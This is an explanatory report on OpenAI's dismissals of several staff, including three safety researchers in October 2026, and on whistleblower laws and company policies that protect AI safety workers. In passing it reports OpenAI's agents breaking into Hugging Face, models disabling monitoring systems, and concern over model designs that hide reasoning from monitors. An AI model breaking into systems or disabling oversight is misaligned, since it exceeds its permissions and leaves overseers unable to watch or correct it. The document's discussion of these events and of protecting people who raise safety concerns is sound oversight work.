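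Some people also speculated that office politics played a part in Aschenbrenner's dismissal, because he was an ally of Ilya Sutskever. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* notes that he apparently did not sign the November 2023 letter demanding Sam Altman's return, which 95% of staff signed. But Jan Leike, Daniel Kokotajlo and the policy researcher Cullen O'Keefe don't appear to have signed it either, and OpenAI is not known to have dismissed any of them.

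### Ryan Beiermeister, January 2026

Ryan Beiermeister was OpenAI's vice president of product policy, the part of the company that writes the rules for using its products. She opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT hold erotic conversations with adults, partly because she doubted OpenAI could keep the material away from teenagers. OpenAI dismissed her in January 2026, citing sex discrimination against a male colleague, and said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. She called the accusation false.

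Aschenbrenner and OpenAI disagree about the same document, but Beiermeister's case involves two separate matters, her views on adult mode and her treatment of a colleague. She could have been right about adult mode and still have been at fault in how she treated the colleague. It would help to know when the colleague complained. If he did so before she spoke against adult mode, retaliation is less likely, though executives could still have used an old complaint as a pretext.

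OpenAI does not seem to have published that date or the findings of any investigation, so the public has little more than an accusation and a denial. The company has a better excuse for silence here than in the other cases, because the details would expose the colleague as well as Beiermeister.

### Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, October 2026

The third case is better documented because the three researchers described their dismissals publicly and reporters learned much about the months before them. All three worked on safety or alignment at OpenAI.

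#### The investigation with METR

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine some of its internal records. Korbak was their main technical contact, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety firings raise awkward questions* that the two groups had access for six days.

The Wall Street Journal reported that the scope of METR's work caused friction inside OpenAI. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep METR from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property, while Korbak argued that METR would get too little access. METR brought in Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, to help read the agents' logs. Korbak messaged him on both OpenAI's internal Slack and Signal, an encrypted messaging app, so OpenAI would have had its own record of only the Slack messages.

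#### The readability of models' reasoning

Greenblatt was also involved in a second dispute. Since late 2024, OpenAI's reasoning models have worked through problems in writing before they answer. Researchers call this text the chain of thought and used it to work out what the agents were doing in the Hugging Face attack. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper urging companies to preserve this way of seeing how models make decisions. Wang was a co-author, along with leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

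The method works only while models do much of their thinking in writing. A model that reasons for longer without writing down its intermediate steps might be more capable, but it would give researchers less to read. In the summer of 2026, Greenblatt drafted a proposal that companies avoid such designs, and Balesni posted a link to it in a Slack channel whose two dozen members included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

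By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He said he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also said he had sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets, after OpenAI authorised him to speak with Greenblatt about it.

On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but left less of its reasoning visible. Pachocki called the reporting "confused", though he too was worried about a race to build models that nobody can monitor. Within weeks, OpenAI told staff that it was investigating the leak.

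The subject made a clash likely. Whether a new design hides a model's reasoning is a safety question, but the design is also one of the company's most valuable secrets. A researcher can hardly discuss the question in detail with an outsider without coming close to revealing the design.

#### The phones and the dismissals

Later in September, OpenAI's security staff called several employees into meetings, including Wang, Korbak and Balesni, and asked these three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni said the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. The researchers had turned on disappearing messages in some of those chats, which deletes each message after a set time.

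A week later, OpenAI called the three to separate 2 p.m. meetings and dismissed them. The Free Press Journal gives the date as 1 October. Korbak wrote that a guard took his badge and walked him out of the building, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026).

The three say they received different reasons.

| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports | OpenAI's comment on it | The researcher's answer |
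|---|---|---|---|
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | None specific to him | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Korbak | He communicated with METR in the wrong way, through "unsanctioned channels" | Signal was not approved, but using it was not the only reason | Talking to METR was his job |
| Wang | She repeatedly opened an executive's email | The access itself was not the problem | She opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it |

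OpenAI had given Wang access to the inbox for recruiting work, according to UA.News' *Fired OpenAI researchers deny data mishandling*. She said she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year before her dismissal.

OpenAI has not said publicly what the three shared. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, while The Wall Street Journal wrote that the company suspected a leak about its model designs. The difference matters because a description of how OpenAI's computer systems fit together would be harder to defend as safety work. It could be valuable to a thief but would reveal little about whether anyone can read a model's reasoning.

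The three deny that they were The Information's source, and Greenblatt denies it too. OpenAI has not publicly accused them of it, although the search for that source led to the phone checks.

The disappearing messages are poor evidence for either side. An investigator will naturally suspect people who delete their conversations with the person under suspicion, but Korbak called the setting "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. OpenAI also had reason to worry about eavesdroppers because, according to the Free Press Journal, the authorities had arrested a man weeks earlier for allegedly bugging sensitive meetings at the company. The setting would also have deleted any messages that could have cleared the researchers.

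#### The letter and OpenAI's reply

On 8 October, the three published a letter to OpenAI's board members and several of its safety and advisory bodies, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* lists. They made three requests, which thezvi reproduces:

- OpenAI should keep its promise to place outside safety auditors inside the company, and should not use the dismissals as a pretext for abandoning it.
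- It should preserve people's ability to monitor frontier models.
- It should keep supporting open dialogue between its own safety researchers and those elsewhere.

They also asked for clear rules on working with outside groups, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". None of these requests was about getting their jobs back. They wrote that they had followed the working norms of the time and coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Those board members and executives could presumably confirm or deny this.

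The researchers were blunter on X. Korbak wrote that he believed OpenAI had dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' thinking. Balesni wrote that the company had dismissed the three "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI replied the next day that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, which contradicts Aschenbrenner's account. It also told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's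 commitment to safety* (2026).

Later in October, OpenAI alleged a "pattern of misconduct", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Over the month, its accusations became more serious but hardly more specific. When TechCrunch asked which policies the three had broken, the company did not answer directly.

OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the three requests. Thezvi points out that OpenAI would have said so whether or not it was sincere, since no company in its position would announce that it opposed open dialogue.

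#### The letter from Congress and the new rules on outside contact

Twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October, asking him to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information, and to keep OpenAI's pause on its most capable models until independent oversight was in place. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it a reason for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups or oversight bodies.

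The letter contained 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November. The questions were good, but individual members of Congress cannot compel a company to answer them. The members called the three "apparent whistleblowers", which assumes part of what the two sides dispute.

California sued OpenAI in November, accusing it of a culture that puts growth and speed above safety, ITPro reported. That claim might eventually force the company to hand over some of its records, though the state's complaint centres on the actions of OpenAI's agents.

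METR was one of the four outside assessors that OpenAI took on in November, so the company had not used the dismissals to end that relationship. OpenAI's announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, includes protocols for discussions with employees. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo Research's assessors may talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Formal conversations go on record, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026).

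These rules give the researchers some of the clarity they asked for. A researcher on the approved list who follows the rules is less likely to be dismissed for talking to Apollo. Someone who is not on the list and fears her managers can't have a substantive conversation with Apollo without OpenAI finding out, even though OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. The rules also cover only the contracted organisations, so she can't learn from them whether she may send a draft to an independent expert.

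### Why outsiders struggle to prove or rule out retaliation

Whether a dismissal is retaliation depends on the employer's motive, but the public sees only what the employer did. A company that wants to get rid of a critic can take the same steps as one that has caught someone leaking secrets: investigate, dismiss the person, issue a short statement about its policies and decline to discuss the details.

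Companies have good reasons to keep personnel matters private, since a detailed accusation could damage a former employee's career, lead to a defamation suit or reveal the information the company wants to protect. Those reasons do not explain why Korbak himself received no written reasons, although lawyers often advise employers to write down as little as possible when they expect a dispute. OpenAI may also have learned from Aschenbrenner's dismissal. He says the company told him its reasons explicitly, which, as thezvi notes, made OpenAI look worse.

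The two explanations can also both be true. Suppose half of a research team discusses its work with friends at other organisations, against a rule that nobody enforces. If the company then dismisses the member who criticises it most for breaking that rule, the employee did break it and the company still retaliated. Both Aschenbrenner and the three researchers say they followed the normal practice of the time. OpenAI says it is extremely forgiving of good-faith mistakes, so either it thought these were more than mistakes or it was less forgiving of these three than of other people.

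Timing is weak evidence because outspoken researchers raise concerns all the time. Suppose one of them makes a serious objection every two months. If the company dismisses her on a random day for an unrelated reason, there is a 50% chance that she made an objection in the previous month. Suppose that a company that retaliates does so within a month 80% of the time. An observer who began by thinking retaliation and an innocent explanation equally likely should then put the probability of retaliation at

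$$\frac{0.8}{0.8+0.5} \approx 62\%$$

These figures are invented, but a modest change of this kind is about all that timing can justify.

The simultaneous meetings also do little to show which explanation is right. The company could have been purging three allies, or ending one investigation into three people who knew the same outsider. Managers also have an ordinary reason to hold such meetings at the same time, since the first person dismissed could otherwise warn the others.

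Some evidence counts against a general purge. The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts* reports the three researchers' claim that nearly 400 OpenAI employees signed the July petition for a slowdown. OpenAI did not dismiss hundreds of people. It had also tolerated some fairly harsh public criticism from these three. Before his dismissal, Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so. Even so, the company may have tolerated criticism but objected to close contact with outside investigators.

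Balesni has suggested a third explanation, writing that part of him hoped it had been "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". Tired investigators could have mistaken deleted messages for a cover-up, in which case OpenAI would have been sincere about its reasons but wrong about the researchers.

Aschenbrenner has the strongest claim of retaliation of the five, because he says OpenAI told him the memo was the deciding factor. The October case is still unclear. OpenAI says it has further evidence, but it has given outsiders no way to judge how serious the violations were. OpenAI later disclosed two cases in which its models had disabled monitoring systems, which supports the researchers' concern about monitoring but does not show that they were dismissed because of it.

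### The records that would settle it

OpenAI probably still has most of the documents that could resolve these disputes.

- The policies on outside contact that applied in the summer of 2026, and any message authorising Balesni to talk to Greenblatt, would show whether he broke a rule.
- The Slack messages between Korbak and Greenblatt would show at least part of what they discussed, even if the Signal messages are gone.
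- Wang's request to the IT department and the inbox's access log would show when she asked to lose her access and how many emails she opened afterwards.
- The investigation file would show when OpenAI first suspected each person, whom else it questioned and what it found.
- Executives' messages about the decision would be the best evidence of motive, although people rarely write down a motive they want to hide.
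- For the earlier cases, the key records are Aschenbrenner's formal warning, the document he sent out, and the dated complaint against Beiermeister.

The disciplinary records of other staff could be just as informative. Suppose 50 OpenAI researchers had discussed work with outsiders on Signal, ten of them had campaigned for more outside oversight, and all three people dismissed came from those ten. If OpenAI had picked three of the 50 at random, the chance of this would be

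$$\frac{\binom{10}{3}}{\binom{50}{3}}=\frac{120}{19{,}600}\approx 0.6\%$$

That would be strong evidence that OpenAI had treated campaigners differently, unless they had also shared more sensitive material than the other 40. (These numbers are invented too, because nobody outside the company knows how many people broke the same rules.)

OpenAI could let an independent lawyer read these files and publish the conclusions without the secrets. The 2024 outside review of Altman's conduct reportedly produced no written report, so a new review would be useful only if OpenAI promised from the start to publish its conclusions. A regulator or a court could also demand the records. The researchers may have trouble bringing a case themselves, because whistleblower laws mostly protect disclosures to the government or inside the company, not to private groups.

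### Whether the remaining staff have gone quiet

Many people predicted that the October dismissals would frighten the researchers' former colleagues. The most direct evidence comes from Korbak, who told The Wall Street Journal that colleagues said they were "afraid to talk to third parties now" and afraid to raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand, and he was in a dispute with OpenAI. But he was close to the people concerned, and people who are afraid to speak are unlikely to let a reporter name them.

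Other former employees expect the same effect. In a post that thezvi quotes, Pamela Mishkin, who used to work at OpenAI, wrote that the dismissals would discourage any dissent by employees. Her experience makes the prediction worth taking seriously, but she was not there to see how her former colleagues reacted. Wang also said she was worried that employees would be too afraid to tell the new auditors what was really going on.

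Thezvi noticed that people at OpenAI had made no public comment on the dismissals, which was unusual at a company whose staff post a lot. Fear could explain the silence, but so could an instruction from the legal department, uncertainty about what the three had done, or a suspicion among colleagues that the researchers really had leaked something.

OpenAI says that its staff argue about safety every day, often in very critical terms. Those arguments could well continue even as staff become more cautious about talking to outsiders, which was the three researchers' main worry. Even a researcher who doesn't believe that OpenAI punishes critics could easily be frightened into caution if she is unsure which conversations the company allows and knows that three colleagues lost their jobs after talking to an outsider.

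The evidence for a chilling effect is therefore plausible but thin. OpenAI could test it by comparing how many safety concerns employees raised internally, and how often they asked to consult outside experts, in the three months before 1 October and the three months after. A sharp fall in requests to consult outside experts would support Korbak's account. The new assessors could also report how many employees outside the approved list tried to contact them, and how many of those withdrew once they learned that OpenAI would have to know.

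## Laws and company policies: what protects an employee who speaks

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report a breach of the law, so they may not help an AI safety researcher who is worried about something that is legal.

A hypothetical researcher at OpenAI in San Francisco tests models for biological dangers. She finds that an unreleased model can guide an untrained person through making a deadly pathogen. Executives read her results, decide that the safeguards are good enough and set a launch date, as the company's safety framework allows. She thinks they are making a terrible mistake. She wants to tell her manager, then a regulator and, if neither acts, a newspaper.

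Even if the law protects an employee who speaks, OpenAI could still dismiss her. The dismissal would be unlawful and she could sue, so the protection's value depends on what she would have to prove and what she could win.

### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. It covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it puts extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed OpenAI and xAI as the only companies publicly known to have passed the computing threshold, and OpenAI as the only one also known to have passed the revenue threshold. Newer models have presumably added companies to both lists.

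The law mainly protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include deaths caused by a stolen or uncontrolled model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. Our researcher almost certainly qualifies. LawAI thinks most employees whose work relates to AI safety probably do too, but notes that a court could limit the term to people who deal with catastrophic risks. Someone like Jacob Coxon, who trained models, would have had a much weaker claim. The definition leaves out contractors and does not mention former employees.

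The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities create a "specific and substantial danger" to the public arising from a catastrophic risk. The law's full text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

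Her pathogen fits this definition well. Other dangers that a safety researcher might reasonably worry about do not.

| What she fears | Does it qualify? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model helps an amateur make a pathogen that could kill thousands | Yes | It gives expert-level help with a biological weapon |
| The model escapes and disrupts a hospital, harming 30 people | No | Too few people |
| Criminals direct the model to attack a power grid, and hundreds die | Probably not | Humans direct the attack |
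| The model encourages self-harm in hundreds of separate conversations | No | There is no single incident |
| A federal agency lawfully uses the model, with fatal results | No | The law exempts lawful federal activity |

The agents' attack on Hugging Face shows how high the threshold is. The attack isn't known to have injured anyone or caused anything like $1 billion in damage, so even an exact prediction of it from an OpenAI employee would not have qualified. The employee would have had to argue that a similar escape could do far more harm.

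The law requires an employee to have only reasonable cause for her belief about how much damage a risk would cause. Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy overstated this burden when she told the San Francisco Public Press that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to show the extent of the damage. But the damage is still hard to estimate, and LawAI worries that the uncertainty will discourage people from reporting.

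The San Francisco Public Press also lists warnings made before any harm as "not protected" in a table comparing SB 53 with other laws, which is wrong for covered employees. Their protection depends on whether the warning concerns a catastrophic risk, which can exist before anyone is hurt. Most kinds of "critical safety incident" do require harm to have happened, but the law uses that term to define which employees are covered.

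#### Whom she can tell

SB 53 protects a researcher who reports a problem to her manager, because it covers reports to anyone with authority over her. It also covers reports to another covered employee who has authority to investigate or fix the problem. It would not clearly protect her if she told a friend on another safety team who has no such authority.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must send monthly updates to the person who filed the report, and share reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least quarterly, excluding any officer or director accused in the report. An employee can therefore reach the board without going through the executives who overruled her.

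An employee who reports anonymously may not stay anonymous for long. If only three people ran the pathogen tests, executives can easily guess who wrote the report, and LawAI points out that nothing explicitly forbids them from trying to find out. LawAI also notes that an employee may use the reporting channel if she acts in good faith, but the law protects her from retaliation only if she also had reasonable cause for her belief.

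An employee can also go to the Attorney General or "a federal authority". Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that the law doesn't specify whether it means California's Attorney General or the federal one. This matters less than it seems, because the federal Attorney General is a federal authority. A more serious uncertainty is whether a member of Congress counts as one.

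The Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' own incident reports, is not on the list. If our researcher warned that office about a danger without alleging a breach of the law, SB 53 would not protect her, even though the office is the state body she might think of first.

The employee would have some protection for warning the state, but no assurance that anyone would act. The Attorney General may pass her report to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government, but nobody in California has a clear duty to stop the launch if OpenAI has not broken a law. The report is also exempt from the state's public records law, and from 2027 the public will see only an annual summary without names.

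SB 53 does not protect an employee who goes to a newspaper, however urgent the danger. It also does not cover warnings to private evaluators such as METR, so researchers who talk to them depend on their company's rules for protection, which were in dispute in the dismissals of October 2026.

#### What happens if OpenAI dismisses her

Suppose OpenAI dismisses her a month after she writes to the Attorney General, and says it did so because she breached its data policy. She must first show that her report probably contributed to the decision. OpenAI then has to prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. This would help her a great deal where the company holds most of the documents, because weak or missing records would count against OpenAI at that stage.

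She can also ask a court for a temporary order before the case ends. In deciding whether to grant it, the judge must consider whether the dismissal would deter her colleagues from speaking. An appeal does not suspend the order. If she wins, the court can make OpenAI pay her legal fees.

The fines are much weaker. The state can fine violators of the whistleblower rules up to $10,000, compared with $1 million for breaking other parts of SB 53. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for a large developer, takes in $10,000 about every ten and a half minutes.

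Luskin criticises SB 53 for not specifying damages or back pay, and for allowing agreements that send disputes to private arbitration. LawAI is more optimistic because the statute adds to existing remedies under California law. A dismissed researcher could therefore probably recover her losses, but only after an expensive lawsuit. Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google, told senators in 2024 that for someone thinking of speaking out, "it's you and you alone against a company making a ton of money".

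#### The amendments of September 2025

Earlier versions of SB 53 protected many more people. A committee analysis by the California Legislature describes a draft that covered contractors as well as employees, and the San Francisco Public Press reports that early drafts also included board members and corporate officers. Amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025 limited protection to covered employees. The expert report that Newsom commissioned, which supposedly inspired the law, had favoured broad protection.

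Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, said companies had pressed for limits because they feared that insiders would reveal proprietary information. He thought it reasonable to balance that concern against public safety. But the law never protected disclosures to the press, and it keeps employees' reports out of public records, so protecting trade secrets is a rather weak reason to exclude contractors who want to warn the Attorney General. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, said he couldn't recall the details of the late changes, and his office wouldn't say who had taken part.

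*More on SB 53*, from the newsletter Out of Control, makes a different objection, that the whistleblower provisions have serious side effects and that California already had significant general protections. But those general protections would cover our researcher only if she suspected a breach of the law.

### When a danger is also a breach of the law

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees in every industry when they tell a manager or a government agency about something they reasonably believe to be illegal. According to a summary by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, employers may not adopt rules that prevent such reports, and the Attorney General runs a hotline for them. The law does not protect our researcher if she alleges only a danger, whether she tells her manager, a regulator or a newspaper.

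However, SB 53 has made the general law much more useful by placing new legal duties on AI companies. A large developer must follow its own safety framework and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Suppose OpenAI published a report saying that the new model gave amateurs no significant help with biological weapons, but our researcher knew that her tests had found the opposite. She could now report a suspected breach to any government agency, including the Office of Emergency Services, and so could an engineer or a recruiter who had seen the results. None of them would need to be a covered employee or estimate the number of deaths. OpenAI could still defend the statement as reasonable and made in good faith.

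Employees have a better chance of protection when a company's promises are specific. If the framework requires two independent tests before a launch and the company runs one, any employee can report the missing test. If the framework promises only "appropriate" testing, the employee has to persuade someone that one test was inappropriate. The company writes the framework and may change it, as long as it publishes any material change with a justification within 30 days. So executives who loosen a promise may reduce what their staff can safely report, perhaps without intending to.

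### Rules against gag clauses

An employee who has the right to report may still believe that a contract forbids it. SB 53 bans contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports, but this would have changed little about OpenAI's old exit papers, because they already let departing staff give information to government agencies. SB 53 would not have stopped OpenAI from asking departing staff to promise not to criticise the company publicly, or from taking equity away from those who refused.

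Since 2022, California has also barred employers from using non-disparagement clauses to hide unlawful acts in the workplace, such as harassment and discrimination. Employers must also give a departing employee at least five business days to consult a lawyer about most separation agreements, a requirement that OpenAI's seven-day deadline would normally have met. These rules don't protect her from a non-disparagement claim if she tells a newspaper about an alleged danger that breaks no law.

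The Securities and Exchange Commission has a broader rule, 21F-17, which prohibits anyone from impeding a person from communicating directly with the commission about a possible breach of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In 2023 the commission fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 over separation agreements that made staff give up whistleblower rewards. The rule therefore applies to private AI companies, which is why the anonymous complaint of 2024 invoked it against OpenAI's agreements.

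The rule helps our researcher only if investors may have been misled. A company breaks securities law if it raises money by lying about its safety tests, but not simply by having a dangerous model. She could take evidence of such a lie to the commission, but the rule doesn't cover a conversation with her manager or a newspaper. In *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that the related ban on retaliation protects only people who report to the commission.

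An employee who speaks would have slightly more protection at Anthropic than at an unlisted company, because Anthropic is now listed. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected shareholder fraud to a manager, a federal agency or a member of Congress. It wouldn't protect an employee for reporting a danger that the company had described honestly to its investors.

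### New York, Illinois and Connecticut

Our researcher would have broader protection in New York. The state's general law protects employees who report a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", whether or not it is illegal. It also covers contractors and former employees, and LawAI notes that significant harm to one person can be enough. She could report to her manager or a public agency, but she would have to tell her manager first unless an exception applied. The law does not protect disclosures to a newspaper.

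New York kept this approach in its own frontier AI law, the RAISE Act. According to the San Francisco Public Press, OpenAI and a political group funded partly by its president, Greg Brockman, lobbied to bring the bill closer to California's SB 53. The final law left AI employees under the existing whistleblower statute, which probably protects them better than a copy of California's special rules would.

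Sayidali and colleagues write that most states protect only reports of lawbreaking, with New York as the exception. Illinois became another exception in 2025, when it extended its general whistleblower law to cover reports of substantial and specific dangers. Our researcher would be protected there if she reported such a danger in good faith to her manager or a government agency. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) reports that Illinois has since adopted a frontier AI framework inspired by SB 53.

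An older Connecticut statute might protect her even if she goes to a newspaper. It lets private-sector employees sue if an employer disciplines them for speech on matters of public concern, and in 2015 the state's supreme court recognised that speech about threats to health and safety deserves strong protection. But the statute doesn't apply if the speech substantially interferes with the employee's work or her relationship with her employer. OpenAI would argue that publishing confidential test results interfered in this way, so she could hardly rely on the statute without legal advice.

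### The European Union and Britain

The European Union's whistleblower directive covers reports of breaches of EU law in certain fields, and since August 2026 it has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. On its face, it is another law that does not cover reports of dangers that are legal.

The AI Act narrows that gap by requiring companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks". If our researcher worked in Paris and thought OpenAI had ignored a serious danger, she could reasonably argue that it was breaching this duty. The Code of Practice, which METR (2026) describes as explaining how a developer can comply, would help her judge what the duty requires. Companies that sign the code are also expected not to retaliate against workers who tell the authorities about systemic risks.

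If she had reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, she could tell her manager or go straight to a public authority. The European AI Office, which enforces the rules for these models, has an online channel for anonymous reports. The directive also protects former staff and contractors, and employers can't use a contract to remove its protections. If her employer punishes her after she reports, it has to prove that it had another reason. The directive also protects relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. LawAI considers this relevant in the San Francisco area, where both partners in a couple often work in AI.

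The directive can also protect an employee who goes to a newspaper. Usually she would first have to report to an authority, and could go to the press only if it took no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. She could go to the press immediately if she had reasonable grounds to believe that the danger to the public was imminent or obvious, or that the authority was unlikely to address the problem. A launch planned for next week might meet that test, but she would be risking her career because a court might disagree.

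Google DeepMind's headquarters are in London, outside the EU. British law protects workers who report what they reasonably believe is a likely danger to someone's health or safety, and they don't have to identify a crime. Workers qualify for protection most easily when they tell a manager. Reports to a regulator are protected only if the regulator is on an official list and responsible for the subject, which is harder to establish for AI than for medicines. Disclosure to the press is protected only under strict conditions, but exceptionally serious dangers can qualify. A contract can't remove these rights. An employee raising the same concern could therefore have more legal protection in London than in San Francisco.

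### The proposed federal law

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced on 15 May 2025, would remove much of this dependence on geography within the United States. The bill (U.S. Congress, 2025) covers current and former employees and independent contractors, whether or not they work on safety.

The bill protects reports of two kinds of problem, "security vulnerabilities" and "AI violations." The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes security vulnerabilities as failures that could let hackers or foreign entities acquire AI technology. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo about foreign theft would have been an example of such a report. AI violations include breaches of federal law and a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger to public safety. Our researcher could therefore report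 the pathogen risk to her manager and then to a federal regulator without having to estimate the number of possible victims or identify a law that was broken.

The ban on retaliation covers threats, harassment and blacklisting as well as dismissal. It also covers what the U.S. Congress calls the terms and conditions of "post-employment". A former employee might therefore be able to challenge a company that excluded her from a share sale because she went to a regulator. The phrase doesn't mention equity, however, and a court would have to decide.

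An employee who won a case under the bill could get her job back, double back pay and compensation, according to BillTrack50. An employment contract could not waive these rights, and an arbitration agreement signed in advance could not keep her out of court. The bill does not offer her a share of any fine.

The advocacy group AIWI wants the bill to include a ban on impeding reports, modelled on the Securities and Exchange Commission's rule. Under the bill, a contract could not take away an employee's rights, but an employee who reads "tell nobody, ever" may obey the clause without discovering that it is void. A ban would give the government grounds to punish a company for writing such a clause, even if nobody had lost a job. AIWI also wants temporary court orders and protection for employees who go public when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent. As drafted, the bill doesn't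 clearly protect an employee who goes to a newspaper.

The bill has had fairly broad support. Three Republican and four Democratic senators sponsor it, and 22 groups wrote in its favour to the committee responsible for it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote.

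In late September, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that any one senator can block. The Legal 500 reported that the bill was still pending on 5 November. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If the bill hasn't passed by then, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it and it would start again in committee. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), and the bill's supporters in both parties could revive it.

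Congress could also weaken employees' existing protection. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that a bipartisan House package would replace frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. It is unclear how much this would affect SB 53's employee provisions. If the package removed California's reporting duties, employees would have fewer breaches of state law to report. Politico reported in November that a later version of one bill in the package would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal rules.

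### What the companies promise

Company policies could fill some of the gaps, because an employer can promise not to punish a warning that no law protects. OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024, after the scandal over its exit papers. Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, any employee can use that policy to report a possible violation of the framework or a problem with how the company carries it out. OpenAI promises to investigate these reports and correct any violations it confirms. It has also run an anonymous hotline for staff since 2024.

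The 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy let staff report violations anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to members of the board if the report concerned that officer's own conduct. Anthropic also promised to protect people who reported violations from retaliation. It later promised not to use non-disparagement terms against people who raise safety concerns, which also helps former staff, who can't easily use an internal channel and no longer have a job to protect.

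These procedures work best for an employee who thinks someone has broken the company's rules. Our researcher thinks the executives followed the rules but made the wrong decision. She can repeat her objection through the hotline, and the board can reverse the decision if it chooses, but the Preparedness Framework gives her no right to an independent appeal on the substance. The executives already know what she thinks, so an outside expert panel with power to delay the launch would help her more than another anonymous form.

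Neither company promises in its safety framework to protect an employee who gives confidential test results to a newspaper, and Anthropic's promise about non-disparagement doesn't add that protection.

#### Outside ratings

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared the safety practices of seven AI companies on 33 indicators, and a panel of outside experts graded them. OpenAI was the only company that had published its full whistleblowing policy. The institute added that OpenAI did so only after the press revealed its restrictive exit terms.

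In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ overall, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five companies a D or lower. These grades combine whistleblowing with many other subjects, including how companies test their models, so they don't show that a worried employee is safer at Anthropic or OpenAI than at Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues' scores for safety frameworks have the same limitation, and both ratings rely heavily on what companies choose to publish.

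A company could earn credit for a clear policy that its staff are too frightened to use. To detect this, a rater would have to survey staff confidentially about whether they had raised a serious concern, what happened next and whether they would do it again. Answers from former employees would be particularly useful, since the most dissatisfied staff may have left.

### Channels and protections compared

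For this table, we assume that our researcher has good evidence of a serious danger and has found no clear breach of the law. "Yes" means she would have a legal claim if the company retaliated.

| Rule or policy | Telling her manager | Telling a regulator | Telling a newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, for covered employees | Yes, if the risk is catastrophic | Yes, for the Attorney General or a federal authority | No |
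| California's general whistleblower law | No | No | No |
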